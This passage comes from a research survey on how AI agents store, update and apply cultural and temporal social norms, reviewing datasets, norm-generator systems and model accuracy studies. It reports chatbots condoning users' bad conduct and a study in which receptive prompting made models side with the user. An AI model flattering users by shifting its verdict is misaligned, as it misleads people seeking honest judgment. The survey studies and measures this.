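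Only 25% of the workers leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. Liberal workers gave more weight to care and fairness than to the other moral foundations, while conservative workers weighted the foundations more evenly. A different group of workers might therefore have given different severity ratings even if no norm had changed.

### When further facts defeat a rule

Most rules of thumb have exceptions that their wording leaves out. A rule is defeasible if it normally supports a conclusion but further facts can overturn that conclusion. Reasoning about norms is therefore non-monotonic, which means that adding a premise can overturn a conclusion. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

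*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an exception that someone has to record, because an agent could not work it out by combining two general rules. It is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

NormBank contains 155,000 norms. Each consists of a behaviour, a setting, a list of conditions and a label of "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". The conditions can concern a person's role, attributes such as age or religion, what else the person is doing, or the environment, including the country and the time of day. The scheme follows the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in social life to actors playing roles in a scene.

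To collect the norms, the researchers reversed the usual task by giving workers a setting and a behaviour and asking them to invent circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Workers joined conditions with "and" and listed alternatives with "or". For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or is a patient and is checking in.

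Attaching conditions to a norm makes some later edits unnecessary. One entry labels smoking a cigar in a limousine as okay if the smoker is an adult, the other person is neither a young child nor bothered by smoke, and the limousine's rules do not forbid it. If the limousine company bans smoking, the entry remains correct and the agent only needs to learn about the ban. But if people came to see smoking in any enclosed space as unacceptable, an editor would have to change the entry's label and check every other setting where someone might smoke.

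To make NormBank this precise, the researchers paid workers a median of $30 an hour and wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions. Outside evaluators still rated only about half of the entries they checked as fully correct. Some errors came from gaps in the workers' knowledge. One worker, who probably knew a Cambodian new year tradition, recorded honouring one's ancestors on that day as normal, while another marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues warn against using NormBank for personal guidance, because it describes what people expect rather than what anyone should do.

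Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, avoided the cost of human writers by using ChatGPT. They began with frames, which are combinations of ten social factors:

- the kind of norm, such as apology or criticism;
- the topic, place and formality of the conversation;
- the culture, which is American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian or Afghan;
- the speakers' ages and genders;
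- their relationship, how close they are and which of them has more power.

A classifier and 30 handwritten rules removed implausible frames, such as a student and a professor discussing trivialities in a police station. ChatGPT then wrote norms for the remaining frames, using templates of the form "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y], under situation [Z]." The researchers deleted near-duplicates and had ChatGPT check whether each norm was correct. This left 155,929 norms from 28,804 frames.

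Raters from each culture gave a sample of the norms an average of 3.83 out of 5 for correctness, but the British norms scored only 3.16. Many norms were too general because ChatGPT had ignored some of the factors in the frame. An entry may therefore look more specific than it is, because it lists age, gender and rank beside a norm that doesn't take them into account.

A developer can update this collection by running the pipeline again with a newer model. However, the result can only reflect changes that the newer model has learned, and a model that has missed a change may accept its own outdated norm when it checks the entry.

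### Norms collected from what people say

Other researchers have looked for norms in dialogue. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier rules came mainly from Reddit and centred on the United States. They collected English and Chinese dialogue from television series, negotiations, text messages and phone calls, and split it into five-line passages. They prompted the language model GPT-3 to propose norms for each passage, then to judge whether each norm was correct and whether the passage supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. More than 20,000 norms passed these checks.

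Some norms differ by culture. For example, in India it is polite to offer guests food and drink even if they decline, while in America it is more common to accept the refusal. People familiar with both cultures could tell which norm in such a pair belonged to which culture about 80% of the time. That does not prove the norms are accurate, because raters can also recognise a stereotype. The norm about Indian hosts came from *Outsourced*, a comedy about an American salesman in India.

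The method could miss the reversal of a norm. To avoid duplicates, the program converts each norm into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards a new norm if its numbers are almost the same as those of a stored one. "It is fine to correct your manager in public" and "It is not fine to correct your manager in public" differ by only one word, so the program could discard the new norm as a duplicate and keep the outdated one. Pham and colleagues use the same similarity threshold to remove duplicates.

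*CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) handles disagreement better, by recording what share of comments agree with each description of a cultural behaviour. Shi and colleagues used language models to extract about 23,000 descriptions from English-language comments on TikTok and Reddit, grouping similar comments and keeping groups with at least five. Each description has eleven fields, including the cultural group, the context, the people involved and what they do. One entry notes that some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes separately, while others are not.

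When opinion shifts, a developer can add new comments and recalculate the share. But that share reflects only the people who chose to comment. The TikTok comments came from posts with hashtags such as "#cultureshock", so the collection probably overrepresents customs that surprise outsiders and misses many that seem too ordinary to mention.

### Norms for talking to an AI

All these collections mainly describe how people should treat one another. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such norms from those people expect an AI to follow when it talks to them. In Egypt, for instance, guests leave a little food on the plate to show they appreciate the host's generosity. An agent that advises a visitor to finish everything gives bad advice about a norm between people, but it has not been rude to the visitor.

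A norm can also apply both to what an agent encourages users to do and to what it does itself. In Canada, people avoid asking about wealth, relationships or politics without an invitation. An agent could break this norm by encouraging a user to ask a colleague about her salary, or by asking the user about his own. Cheng and colleagues note that even then, people may expect different behavior from an AI than from a person, since they may want the AI to be more deferential.

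The distinction matters when only one of the two norms changes. If users come to prefer blunt feedback from an AI, an editor should change how the agent talks to them without changing its advice about how to talk to a host. An agent with a single entry for politeness could start advising guests to be blunt with their hosts. Existing datasets focus on relations between people, so they give researchers few norms for AI that could be edited.

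*Cultural Compass* also labels whether a norm concerns behaviour, belief or language, and whether its wording describes a practice or prescribes one. "People here arrive on time" and "Arrive on time" can express the same norm. An agent that missed this difference might treat an observation about a group as an instruction.

### The manager's plan in three schemes

The table below shows what each format can record, using the earlier example of a user who told a manager in front of the team that his plan was wrong. The illustrative entries express the rule against embarrassing a senior person in public, and the last column gives the edit needed if the user moved to a firm where people argue openly.

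| Scheme | Entry | Edit for the new firm |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | "It's rude to criticise your boss in front of the team." Judgment: bad. Foundation: authority. Cultural pressure: against. Legality: legal. | Add "It's good to voice disagreement openly." The entries do not show which rule applies at which firm. |
| NormBank | It is unexpected to "criticise a plan" in an "office" when the person's role is "team member", the other person's role is "manager" and there are people around. | Add the condition that the firm's custom is not "open debate", and a second entry that makes criticism okay where it is. |
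| Multi-Cultural Norm Base | Frame: criticism, office affairs, formal, chief and subordinate, American. Norm: "In American culture, it is good to criticise a chief's plan in private." | Rewrite the norm to mention the firm, since the frame has no field for it. Otherwise the edit changes the rule for every American office. |

The frame also lacks a field for an audience, because it describes a conversation between two people. Only the wording of the norm can show whether a remark is made in a meeting or in private, which is the detail that matters most to this user. NormBank has a condition for whether other people are around, and its workers could add their own conditions.

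NormBank's label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will probably do, which Bicchieri treats as separate expectations. In the earlier example, a firm asks its staff to challenge managers, but the staff keep quiet. Speaking up is a duty there but is unlikely to happen, so no single label would describe it correctly.

### Dates and authorities

Two of these schemes can include dates. NormBank has "time period" among its possible conditions, so an entry could apply only to the 1970s. CultureBank gives a time range for its descriptions, and Shi and colleagues urge other researchers to consider time too. CultureBank's TikTok comments date from May 2019 to August 2023, but a comment's date shows when someone discussed a custom, not when the custom began or ended.

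Database designers distinguish when a fact was true from when someone recorded it. An agent should store both dates for each norm. If a user explains today how people addressed their bosses in 1975, the agent should record the norm under today's date, mark it as true in 1975, and not apply it to her current job.

None of the schemes has a dedicated field for who set a norm or who can withdraw it. *Cultural Compass* comes closest with its "basis of adherence", which separates norms backed by laws or organisational rules from those people learn informally. This identifies the type of authority but not which legislature, employer or family holds it. Cheng and colleagues left this field out of their tests of language models because filling it in would have required a legal assessment. NormSage links its norms to the conversations they came from, but the speaker may have no authority over the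 norm, as when a character in a comedy states a rule.

If norms are recorded without dates, an agent cannot tell whether two conflicting norms reflect a change over time or a disagreement between people. Galarnyk and colleagues report that workers produced Social Chemistry 101 between November 2019 and May 2020. One of its rules is that it is good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost. By the spring of 2020, health authorities were advising people not to shake hands because of the coronavirus. If a worker had added a rule against handshakes that April, the two rules would have looked like a difference of opinion, because nothing in the collection would have shown that one had temporarily replaced the other.

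No one knows how quickly such collections become unreliable. In their paper on NormBank, Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how fast it goes out of date. Its workers were all in the United States in 2022, which gives the whole dataset a date even where individual entries lack one. A developer could use that date as a rough warning that entries may be outdated, but manners and contested moral questions change at different speeds.

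Without a record of who has authority over a rule, an agent can't tell whether someone has validly changed it. A manager who invites the team to criticise his plan in public waives the rule that protects him from embarrassment, but a new colleague who tells the user that the manager won't mind is only offering an opinion. An agent that stored both statements as plain rules would give them equal weight, and it wouldn't know who could later restore the original rule.

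### Sentences or fields

Norms written as plain sentences are easy to add, and a language model can read them without conversion. A user can state a new rule in the middle of a conversation. But people rarely mention the limits of a rule that seems obvious to them, so the sentence may not specify when the rule applies.

Fields make those limits explicit and let a program search by them. Shi and colleagues chose fields for CultureBank because free text is hard to search and filter. But no set of fields covers everything. When NormBank's workers specified what else a person was doing, they had to type in their own value 59% of the time because it wasn't on the menu. More fields also mean more combinations to fill. The values that Pham and colleagues list for their ten factors allow more than 60 million frames. Their collection covers fewer than 29,000, though many of the possible frames would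 be absurd.

Better language models have made it more attractive to write norms as sentences. In 2023, Ziems and colleagues worried that a long list of conditions might not fit into a model's input. Current models accept far longer prompts, so a developer can write an exception such as "unless the manager has asked for objections" in ordinary words. Fields remain useful for information a program needs to find or remove a rule, especially the group and period it applies to and the person who set it.

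An entry for the user at the new firm could combine the sentence "It is fine to criticise a plan in meetings" with fields for her team, the date the rule took effect and the manager who announced it. If she changes jobs, a program can find the entry by its team field and stop applying it to her current work, but keep it for questions about the firm she left.

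## How does an agent base its feedback on a rule?

Suppose an agent has found the rule for the user's new firm, "It is fine to criticise a plan in meetings." It still has to write a reply that follows from the rule, which does not specify what tone to use or what to suggest. A model can learn to do this by training on examples in which a person chose a rule and then wrote feedback based on it. Researchers have also used separate models for the rule and the reply, so that a developer can change one without changing the other.

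### Feedback written from rules

ProsocialDialog was the first large collection of such feedback. Kim and colleagues built it because the chatbots of 2022 tended to agree with whatever users said. When a user admitted to seeing someone overdose and telling nobody, three leading models condoned the silence. Other systems changed the subject with a stock phrase, which interrupts the conversation and can shut down harmless talk about race or gender.

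The researchers started from short descriptions of bad conduct. They took 62% of these from Social Chemistry 101, keeping situations in which the narrator was probably in the wrong. Another 21% came from a corpus of offensive posts annotated with the stereotype behind each one, and 17% came from ETHICS, a benchmark that includes short stories about clearly right or wrong acts.

GPT-3 turned each description of conduct into an opening line, such as "not getting treatment for my sick child" into "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child". It then drafted a question asking the speaker to explain, and an answer in which the speaker persisted in the conduct. Kim and colleagues used a model for this part because no large collection of such conversations existed and writing unethical or toxic remarks could harm the workers.

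Next, a paid worker read the exchange and selected one or two rules of thumb from a list, or wrote new ones. About 60% of the rules were new. The worker then wrote a reply that guided the speaker towards the rule. In one dialogue, a parent has frightened a child with a story about monsters under the bed to get her to sleep in the parent's bed. The worker based the reply on two rules, that children should sleep on their own and that parents should not try to scare them, and advised the parent to let the child sleep in her own bed and to be honest with her.

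GPT-3 answered as the problematic speaker and a worker responded again, for up to six turns in all. Workers also corrected earlier lines, and three other workers checked each dialogue for incoherent or harsh replies. The researchers had 13.9% of the dialogues redone after the first check and 3.5% after the second. The final collection has 58,137 dialogues and 160,295 distinct rules.

Three workers also judged whether the problematic speaker's remarks were casual, needed caution or needed human intervention, as in a medical emergency. One vote for intervention was enough to assign that label. The labels describe what the agent should do next rather than whether a topic is sensitive, so an ordinary conversation about a minority is not considered unsafe just because of its subject.

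### Canary and Prost

Kim and colleagues trained two models on the dialogues. One of them, Canary, reads the conversation so far, c, and writes a safety label s followed by any rules r that apply. If the label is "casual", it writes no rule. Training raises p(s, r | c), the probability that Canary assigns to the workers' label and rules for that conversation.

Prost writes the agent's replies. One version learns p(u | c), the probability of a reply u given the conversation. Another learns p(u, r | c), which means that it writes a rule and then a reply. The chain rule of probability splits this into two parts:

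p(u, r | c) = p(r | c) × p(u | c, r)

Here p(r | c) is the probability of the rule given the conversation, which corresponds to norm inference. The term p(u | c, r) is the probability of the reply given both the conversation and the rule, which corresponds to norm application.

The researchers kept Canary and Prost separate so that a developer could update Canary when norms or safety criteria change, without retraining the whole dialogue agent. This only works if the agent takes its rules from Canary. The version of Prost that writes its own rule has p(r | c) stored in its own weights, so updating Canary would not affect it unless a developer replaced Prost's rule with Canary's before Prost wrote the reply. Kim and colleagues tested Canary's rules with GPT-3 instead of Prost.

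Canary was a useful but unreliable source of rules. Its best version, which had first been trained on the moral judgments used to train Delphi, predicted the right safety label 77.1% of the time. It sometimes generated rules unrelated to the conversation or labeled a casual remark as needing caution.

### How much did the rules help?

Rules improved Prost's replies only slightly. The F1 score measures how many words a reply shares with the one a worker wrote. Prost scored 30.30 without a rule, 31.13 when it generated a rule first, and 32.78 when it received the rule the worker had chosen. The last gain may partly reflect shared vocabulary, since a worker who writes from a rule is likely to repeat some of its words.

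A good reply in different words gets a low F1 score, so people also compared replies to 400 test conversations. They judged the versions with and without rules to be tied in 69.8% of comparisons on prosociality, meaning how well a reply encourages ethical behaviour that follows social norms. On overall quality, they preferred the version with rules 29.6% of the time and the version without them 21.9%. The version with rules did slightly worse on respect (9.7% against 10.9%). Judges preferred Prost to GPT-3 by 75.2% to 10.7%, but only Prost had been trained on dialogues of this kind.

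Rules made more difference when Prost responded to offensive remarks from Reddit. It disagreed with 38.7% of them when it wrote a rule first and 14.8% when it did not. However, an automatic classifier flagged 19.3% of the replies with rules as offensive, compared with 6.0% of those without. Kim and colleagues think the classifier misread replies that repeat a slur or stereotype in order to reject it. They found negation words in 88% of the replies with rules and 72% of the others. That fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a reply can contain "not" and still be offensive.

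Canary's rules had a larger effect on GPT-3. The researchers took 600 conversations that Canary had not labelled casual and added a line to GPT-3's prompt saying that the second speaker "is trying to gently explain" the rule. Judges preferred the replies with rules two to three times as often as those without, both overall and for prosociality. They also preferred replies based on Canary's rules to replies based on irrelevant or random ones, by 55.7% to 28.4%, so the content of the rule mattered, not only the request for gentleness.

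Kim and colleagues expect an agent trained on their dialogues to adjust its feedback when it receives new rules, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices test this with rules from another culture or period. The closest test is the comparison with random rules, which shows that a bad rule makes replies worse. To show adaptation, an agent would have to write a good reply based on a rule that contradicts the one it learned.

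### NormCraft: training only the norm generator

A recent system keeps the same separation but trains only the model that states the norms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, fine-tune a norm generator G and leave a separate responder R frozen. For a user's message x, the system computes:

n = G(P₁(x))

y = R(P₂(x, n))

Given prompt P₁, the generator G writes the norms n relevant to the message. The responder R then receives prompt P₂, which contains the message and n, and writes the reply y. Because the norms are ordinary text, the same generator can work with many different responders.

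Canary learned its rules from conversations in which somebody had usually done something wrong. NormCraft's generator also learned from scenarios in which people behaved well or had not yet acted. Its training data came from 610 statements of norms in 124 countries and regions. For 340 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenarios: one before anyone has acted, one in which the person follows the norm and one in which the person breaks it. In one scenario of the first kind, a visitor to a home in Israel sees a pile of shoes by the door and hesitates. The other 270 statements each had a single scenario in which someone broke the norm, which brought the total to 1,290 examples.

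The generator has to state the same norm whether the person follows it or breaks it, which discourages it from treating whatever the person did as the local custom. For most breaches, the text it learns to write also explains how the conduct departs from the norm. In one example, a visitor in Iraq follows the host into a side room to continue a conversation. The text states that guests stay with the family in the main room, that following the host departs from this norm, and that the norm keeps conversation within the group. The text leaves out advice, which the responder writes.

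Fine-tuning the nine-billion-parameter generator took 37 minutes on one graphics processor, so a developer could realistically repeat it when norms change, as long as someone supplied the new norms.

### What NormCraft added to the replies

The main test used questions from *SafeWorld*, a benchmark of norms and laws around the world. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo list norms and laws in the 50 most populous countries, had people check them, and then generated questions about situations where those norms and laws apply. For example, a green hat is a harmless gift in many countries but offensive in China.

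Zhang and colleagues used 483 of the questions about cultural norms. Each has a reference norm that the generator and responder do not see. An LLM judge lists the norms stated in a reply and compares them with the reference. Coverage is the share of replies in which at least one stated norm matches the reference, and faithfulness is the average share of a reply's stated norms that match it. If a reply states four norms and one matches, it counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness.

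The responder in the main test was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. Two people also scored replies to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them:

| Source of the reply | Coverage (judge) | Faithfulness (judge) | Coverage (people) | Faithfulness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Responder fine-tuned on sample replies | 58.8% | 39.1% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
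| Responder with untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | – | – |
| Responder with untrained generator shown three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| Responder with trained generator (NormCraft) | 76.8% | 53.2% | 73.0% | 45.8% |

NormCraft raised coverage from 52.4% to 76.8%. Its generator, which had more than twice as many parameters as the responder, already reached 72.7% before training, so training added only 4.1 points. Training improved faithfulness more, by a further 9.8 points.

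For 407 of the 483 questions, the prompts also told the generator that the user's situation involved a violated norm and asked for that norm. An agent in ordinary use would first have to work out whether anyone had violated a norm. The other 76 questions describe people who followed the norm, and their prompts gave no such hint. Training helped most on these questions, raising coverage from 65.8% to 76.3% and faithfulness from 29.5% to 45.4%. But these scores are hard to interpret, because a helpful answer to someone who has done nothing wrong need not mention a norm. For this reason, Yin and colleagues do not apply either measure to such questions.

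The human scores support separating the two models more clearly than they support the training. People found the matching norm in NormCraft's replies more often than in the responder's own, by 22 percentage points. But they scored the untrained generator that had seen three examples slightly higher than NormCraft. The difference in coverage was two points, with a 95% interval from 14 points in that generator's favour to 10 points in NormCraft's, so 50 questions are too few to tell which is better.

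The results were different on 1,885 questions based on CultureBank's descriptions. NormCraft barely changed coverage, from 81.3% to 81.6%. It raised faithfulness from 17.2% to 28.1%, but fine-tuning the responder raised it to 34.9%. On a multiple-choice test of social studies, however, the fine-tuned responder's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 83.5%, mainly because it answered in the wrong format. NormCraft raised the frozen responder's accuracy to 97.7%. A developer whose agent answers only one kind of question might do better to train the agent directly, but would then have to retrain it when norms change.

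The same trained generator increased coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points for all fourteen frozen responders that Zhang and colleagues tried. Larger responders generally gained less. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models would probably gain even less as responders. Those models can already serve as norm generators without special training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator, the small responder reached 84.3% coverage, which was higher than with NormCraft, but faithfulness was lower, at 49.4%.

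A separate generator can also introduce errors. If it produces a norm that is wrong or too broad, the responder may follow that norm, even though the prompt includes a warning that the norms may be wrong. NormCraft has no confidence estimates for its norms and no procedure for resolving conflicts between them.

### Repairing a breach

Users often ask for advice after breaking a norm, when they also need to know what to do about it. *RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides this task into four steps for conversations set in Chinese culture. A model detects the breach, estimates whether its impact is high or low, proposes a remedy and explains why the remedy works. The remedy can reword the remark more politely or tell the speaker what to do, such as accept an invitation instead of refusing it. For 100 breaches, reviewers judged 96% of the human-written remedies and 87% of ChatGPT's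 to be effective.

Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, extended this work to English, Chinese and Korean. They used GPT-4.1 to create 10,800 dialogues, a third of which show someone breaking a norm and then repairing the damage. Most repairs took several steps, and the most common order differed by language:

| Language | Most common order of repair | Share of repair dialogues |
|---|---|---|
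| English | Explain, apologise, offer compensation | 33% |
| Chinese | Apologise, explain, offer compensation | 29% |
| Korean | Show empathy, apologise, explain | 32% |

Even the most common order accounts for only about a third of the dialogues in each language, so an agent should not treat it as a rule. Native speakers or cultural experts checked the underlying norms, but GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, so the percentages describe how the model portrays repair, which may differ from what people do.

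Hong and colleagues tested whether such dialogues improve an agent by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of their data and another on NormDial, an older collection that does not model repair. Both copies then continued 100 conversations from ProsocialDialog in which someone had broken a norm. Judges preferred the copy trained on the new data 82% of the time. The two collections differ in other ways, so the repair dialogues may not explain the preference. Hong and colleagues also call their norms a time-bounded snapshot and leave the study of how norms change to later work.

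### Tactful feedback

An agent can apply the right rule and still annoy the user so much that she ignores the advice. Kim and colleagues drew three strategies from research on persuasion and feedback: ask a question before objecting, show empathy when disagreeing, and suggest a better alternative instead of only criticising.

An experiment with chatbots supports this gentle approach. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the United States to imagine planning to go against good advice, for instance by eating fast food despite high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to correct them. A direct chatbot told people what they should and should not do, while a polite one suggested an alternative, often by asking whether they had considered it. The polite chatbot made people less angry and felt less like a threat to their freedom,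 and they rated it more persuasive, though some found it boring.

Cox and colleagues also tested a chatbot that let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself. Participants found it more surprising than the polite chatbot, and it made them about as angry as the direct one. They were acting out an assigned plan, so the study measured their impressions rather than whether they changed their behaviour.

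A greater danger is that a gentle tone will change the verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied receptive language, which shows that the speaker has considered the other person's view while disagreeing with it. The study took replies that told Reddit users they were in the wrong and had language models reword them more receptively without changing the verdict. In a test with 200 people, reworded human comments scored 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Participants who agreed that the Reddit user was in the wrong also preferred the reworded comments. Replies originally written by language models improved by only 0.13 points, partly because they were already more receptive.

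Isley and colleagues then checked whether asking a model to be receptive makes it side with the user. They gave the model the same story twice, once as the user's own account and once in the third person. A pair of replies scored 1 if the model blamed the user more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the user less, and ½ if it blamed the user equally in both. An average of 0.5 means the model does not favour people who tell their own story.

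Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 0.49. Simply telling the models to be more receptive raised the averages to 0.56 and 0.54, so both had begun to side with the user. When each model instead wrote its answer first and then reworded it without changing the judgment, the averages were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive. An agent should therefore judge the conduct before choosing how to phrase its judgment.

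The way the agent gives feedback also has to suit the user's culture. Someone used to blunt advice may not realise that "Have you considered speaking to him privately?" is a criticism.

### The manager's plan under each rule

These stages can be applied to the user who wrote, "I told my manager in front of the team that his plan was wrong."

Suppose the rule is that one should not embarrass a senior person in public. A norm generator would state the rule and point out that speaking up in front of the team conflicts with it. The responder would conclude that the objection was acceptable but the setting was not before choosing its words. It could write, "You clearly cared about getting the plan right, and your concern may well be sound. Raising it in front of everyone may have embarrassed him, though. Could you see him alone, apologise for the way it came out and then take him through the problem?"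 This reply shows empathy, gives a verdict and suggests a repair.

Now suppose the rule is that voicing disagreement openly is good. The user has done nothing wrong, so Canary should label her remark "casual" and write no rule. The responder would then have no information that this team values open disagreement, so it would fall back on its default norm and might caution her anyway. Updating Canary for this team would mean changing both the safety label and the rule, because the responder cannot determine from the label alone why her conduct was fine.

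NormCraft's generator also states norms that people have followed, so it could pass the rule to the responder. The responder could then write, "On a team that expects people to challenge plans, you did the right thing. If he is still deciding, you could send him the figures behind your objection." The responder should not suggest an apology, since that would imply she had broken a norm.

If both rules apply, the generator can list both but does not rank them, so the responder has to weigh them itself or ask the user which matters more on her team. The order of the list might influence the reply, although NormCraft gives that order no meaning.

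Zhang and colleagues measured whether replies mention the right norm for each situation. They did not test the same message under the opposite rule, so their results do not show whether the verdict would reverse.

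## What do language models already know about norms in different places and periods?

When nobody gives an agent a rule, it must rely on what its language model learned in training. Researchers have measured this knowledge mainly by asking models to guess survey results. In 2025, leading models guessed average American opinion more accurately than almost all the Americans in one study. Models tested in 2026 were much worse at estimating how everyday manners differ between countries, and most could hardly tell which manners had changed over twenty years.

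### Guessing what Americans think

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview or playing cards in church. 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 ("extremely inappropriate") to 9 ("extremely appropriate"). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a leading model of early 2025 that OpenAI has since retired, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked for each estimate five times and averaged the answers.

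To compare the model with the participants, they calculated a mean absolute error for each:

MAE = (|r₁ − m₁| + |r₂ − m₂| + … + |rₙ − mₙ|) / n

Here r is a person's or model's rating of a scenario, m is the participants' average rating of it, and n is the number of scenarios. Someone who rates a scenario 5 when the average is 6.5 is off by 1.5 points. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to match, it still beat 553 of them. Three models from later in 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, beat between 96% and 98.7% of participants under the same rounding.

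This scoring favours the model, which had to predict the average rating, while participants gave their own opinions. If half of them rated kissing at the cinema 2 and the other half rated it 8, the average would be 5 and every participant would be off by 3 points. A model that answered 5 would be exactly right, although nobody held that view. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a standard they think others share, rather than a personal taste, but they still list the difference between the tasks as a limitation.

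### Why more models don't help much

The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than participants did, and all four rated mumbling there less acceptable. Three of them also rated reading in church far too low, Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.1 points. Strimling and colleagues suspect that these low ratings reflect private reading during the service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. They also suggest that films and novels make kissing at the cinema look more acceptable than it is.

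Shared mistakes matter because averaging only removes errors that differ. As Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains, people who make a forecast are wrong in partly independent ways, so their errors cancel out when someone averages their answers. If the errors of n models all have variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

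If the models' errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would shrink towards zero as n grew. The correlations between the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.5. At that mean, even an unlimited number of models would leave about half the variance and reduce the typical error by less than a third.

Much the same team tested this in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). This time, 320 people and six models all estimated the average American's rating. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings, as if every scenario were simply right or wrong, even though the researchers had asked for a population average. But each person erred in a different way, so averaging their guesses made them much more accurate, while averaging the models' guesses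 changed little. Groups that combined people and models did better than either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which adding more models to a group soon stopped helping, while adding more people continued to help.

A developer who wants to check an agent's norms would therefore gain little by asking several other models. People can catch mistakes that all the models share, even if each person knows less than the models do.

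### From one country to ninety

Early work on other countries focused more on contested moral questions than on manners. In 2023, Ramezani and Xu examined whether English-language models captured how countries differ over divorce and homosexuality. Later research found that models represented some societies better than others. For example, a study described by UMass (2026) found that GPT-4o estimated people's moral concerns more accurately for Western nations.

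In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) reused the survey in which people from 90 societies rated 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. They asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings. The table shows how well the estimates matched the survey. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the survey, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

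| Model | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Correlation across societies for one scenario | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models were much better at predicting how norms differ between situations than between societies. They could predict that Egyptians find shouting at a funeral worse than laughing at a party, but they were poor at predicting whether Egyptians mind eating on a bus more than Brazilians do. Their ratings also differed too little between societies. Sampling noise in the survey explains only a small part of this, since correcting for it raised the estimated spread to between 47% and 54% of the real one. Within a society, the models' ratings were more spread out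 than people's, so the models don't avoid extreme numbers in general.

Accuracy varied by behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey results at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. All four models did best on behaviour that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour, which gives models more text to learn from. If so, everyday implicit norms would be the hardest for models to learn, because people seldom write down what seems obvious. This explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

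Errors were smaller for more developed countries, but this is weak evidence that models know those countries better. These countries also had more typical norms and drew a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and both features make a society easier to predict. When the researchers accounted for these features, most of the difference in errors disappeared.

The models outperformed a smaller share of individual respondents than in the American study. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's averages than 82% of its respondents did. The other three models beat between 46% and 58% of respondents. The results varied widely, and in one society GPT-5.4 beat only 2%.

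### The default norm and the effect of naming a country

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, which reveals their default norms. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to the ones it gave for Australia, followed by the United States.

Each model's default answers resemble its own picture of America, which is not especially close to what Americans in the survey said. When the researchers compared the default answers with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The survey therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that the models follow American norms by default.

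Naming a country in the prompt does not always bring a model's answers closer to that country's culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) scored models on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six scales for comparing national cultures, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Telling the models which culture to represent brought them 22% closer to India's scores, 19% closer to Japan's, 17% closer to China's and 13% closer to the United States', but moved them about 4% further from Iran's and 14% further from France's. The effect also varied by model, and the older Llama 3.1 was further off overall when told the culture than when not. A developer who adds a country to the prompt should therefore check whether the answers have improved for that country.

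### The language of the prompt

A user who writes in Polish gives the agent a clue about which norms apply, even if she never mentions Poland. To test whether models use such clues, Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the local languages of 16 societies. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated spread between societies grew, closing 22% to 69% of the gap left by English prompts.

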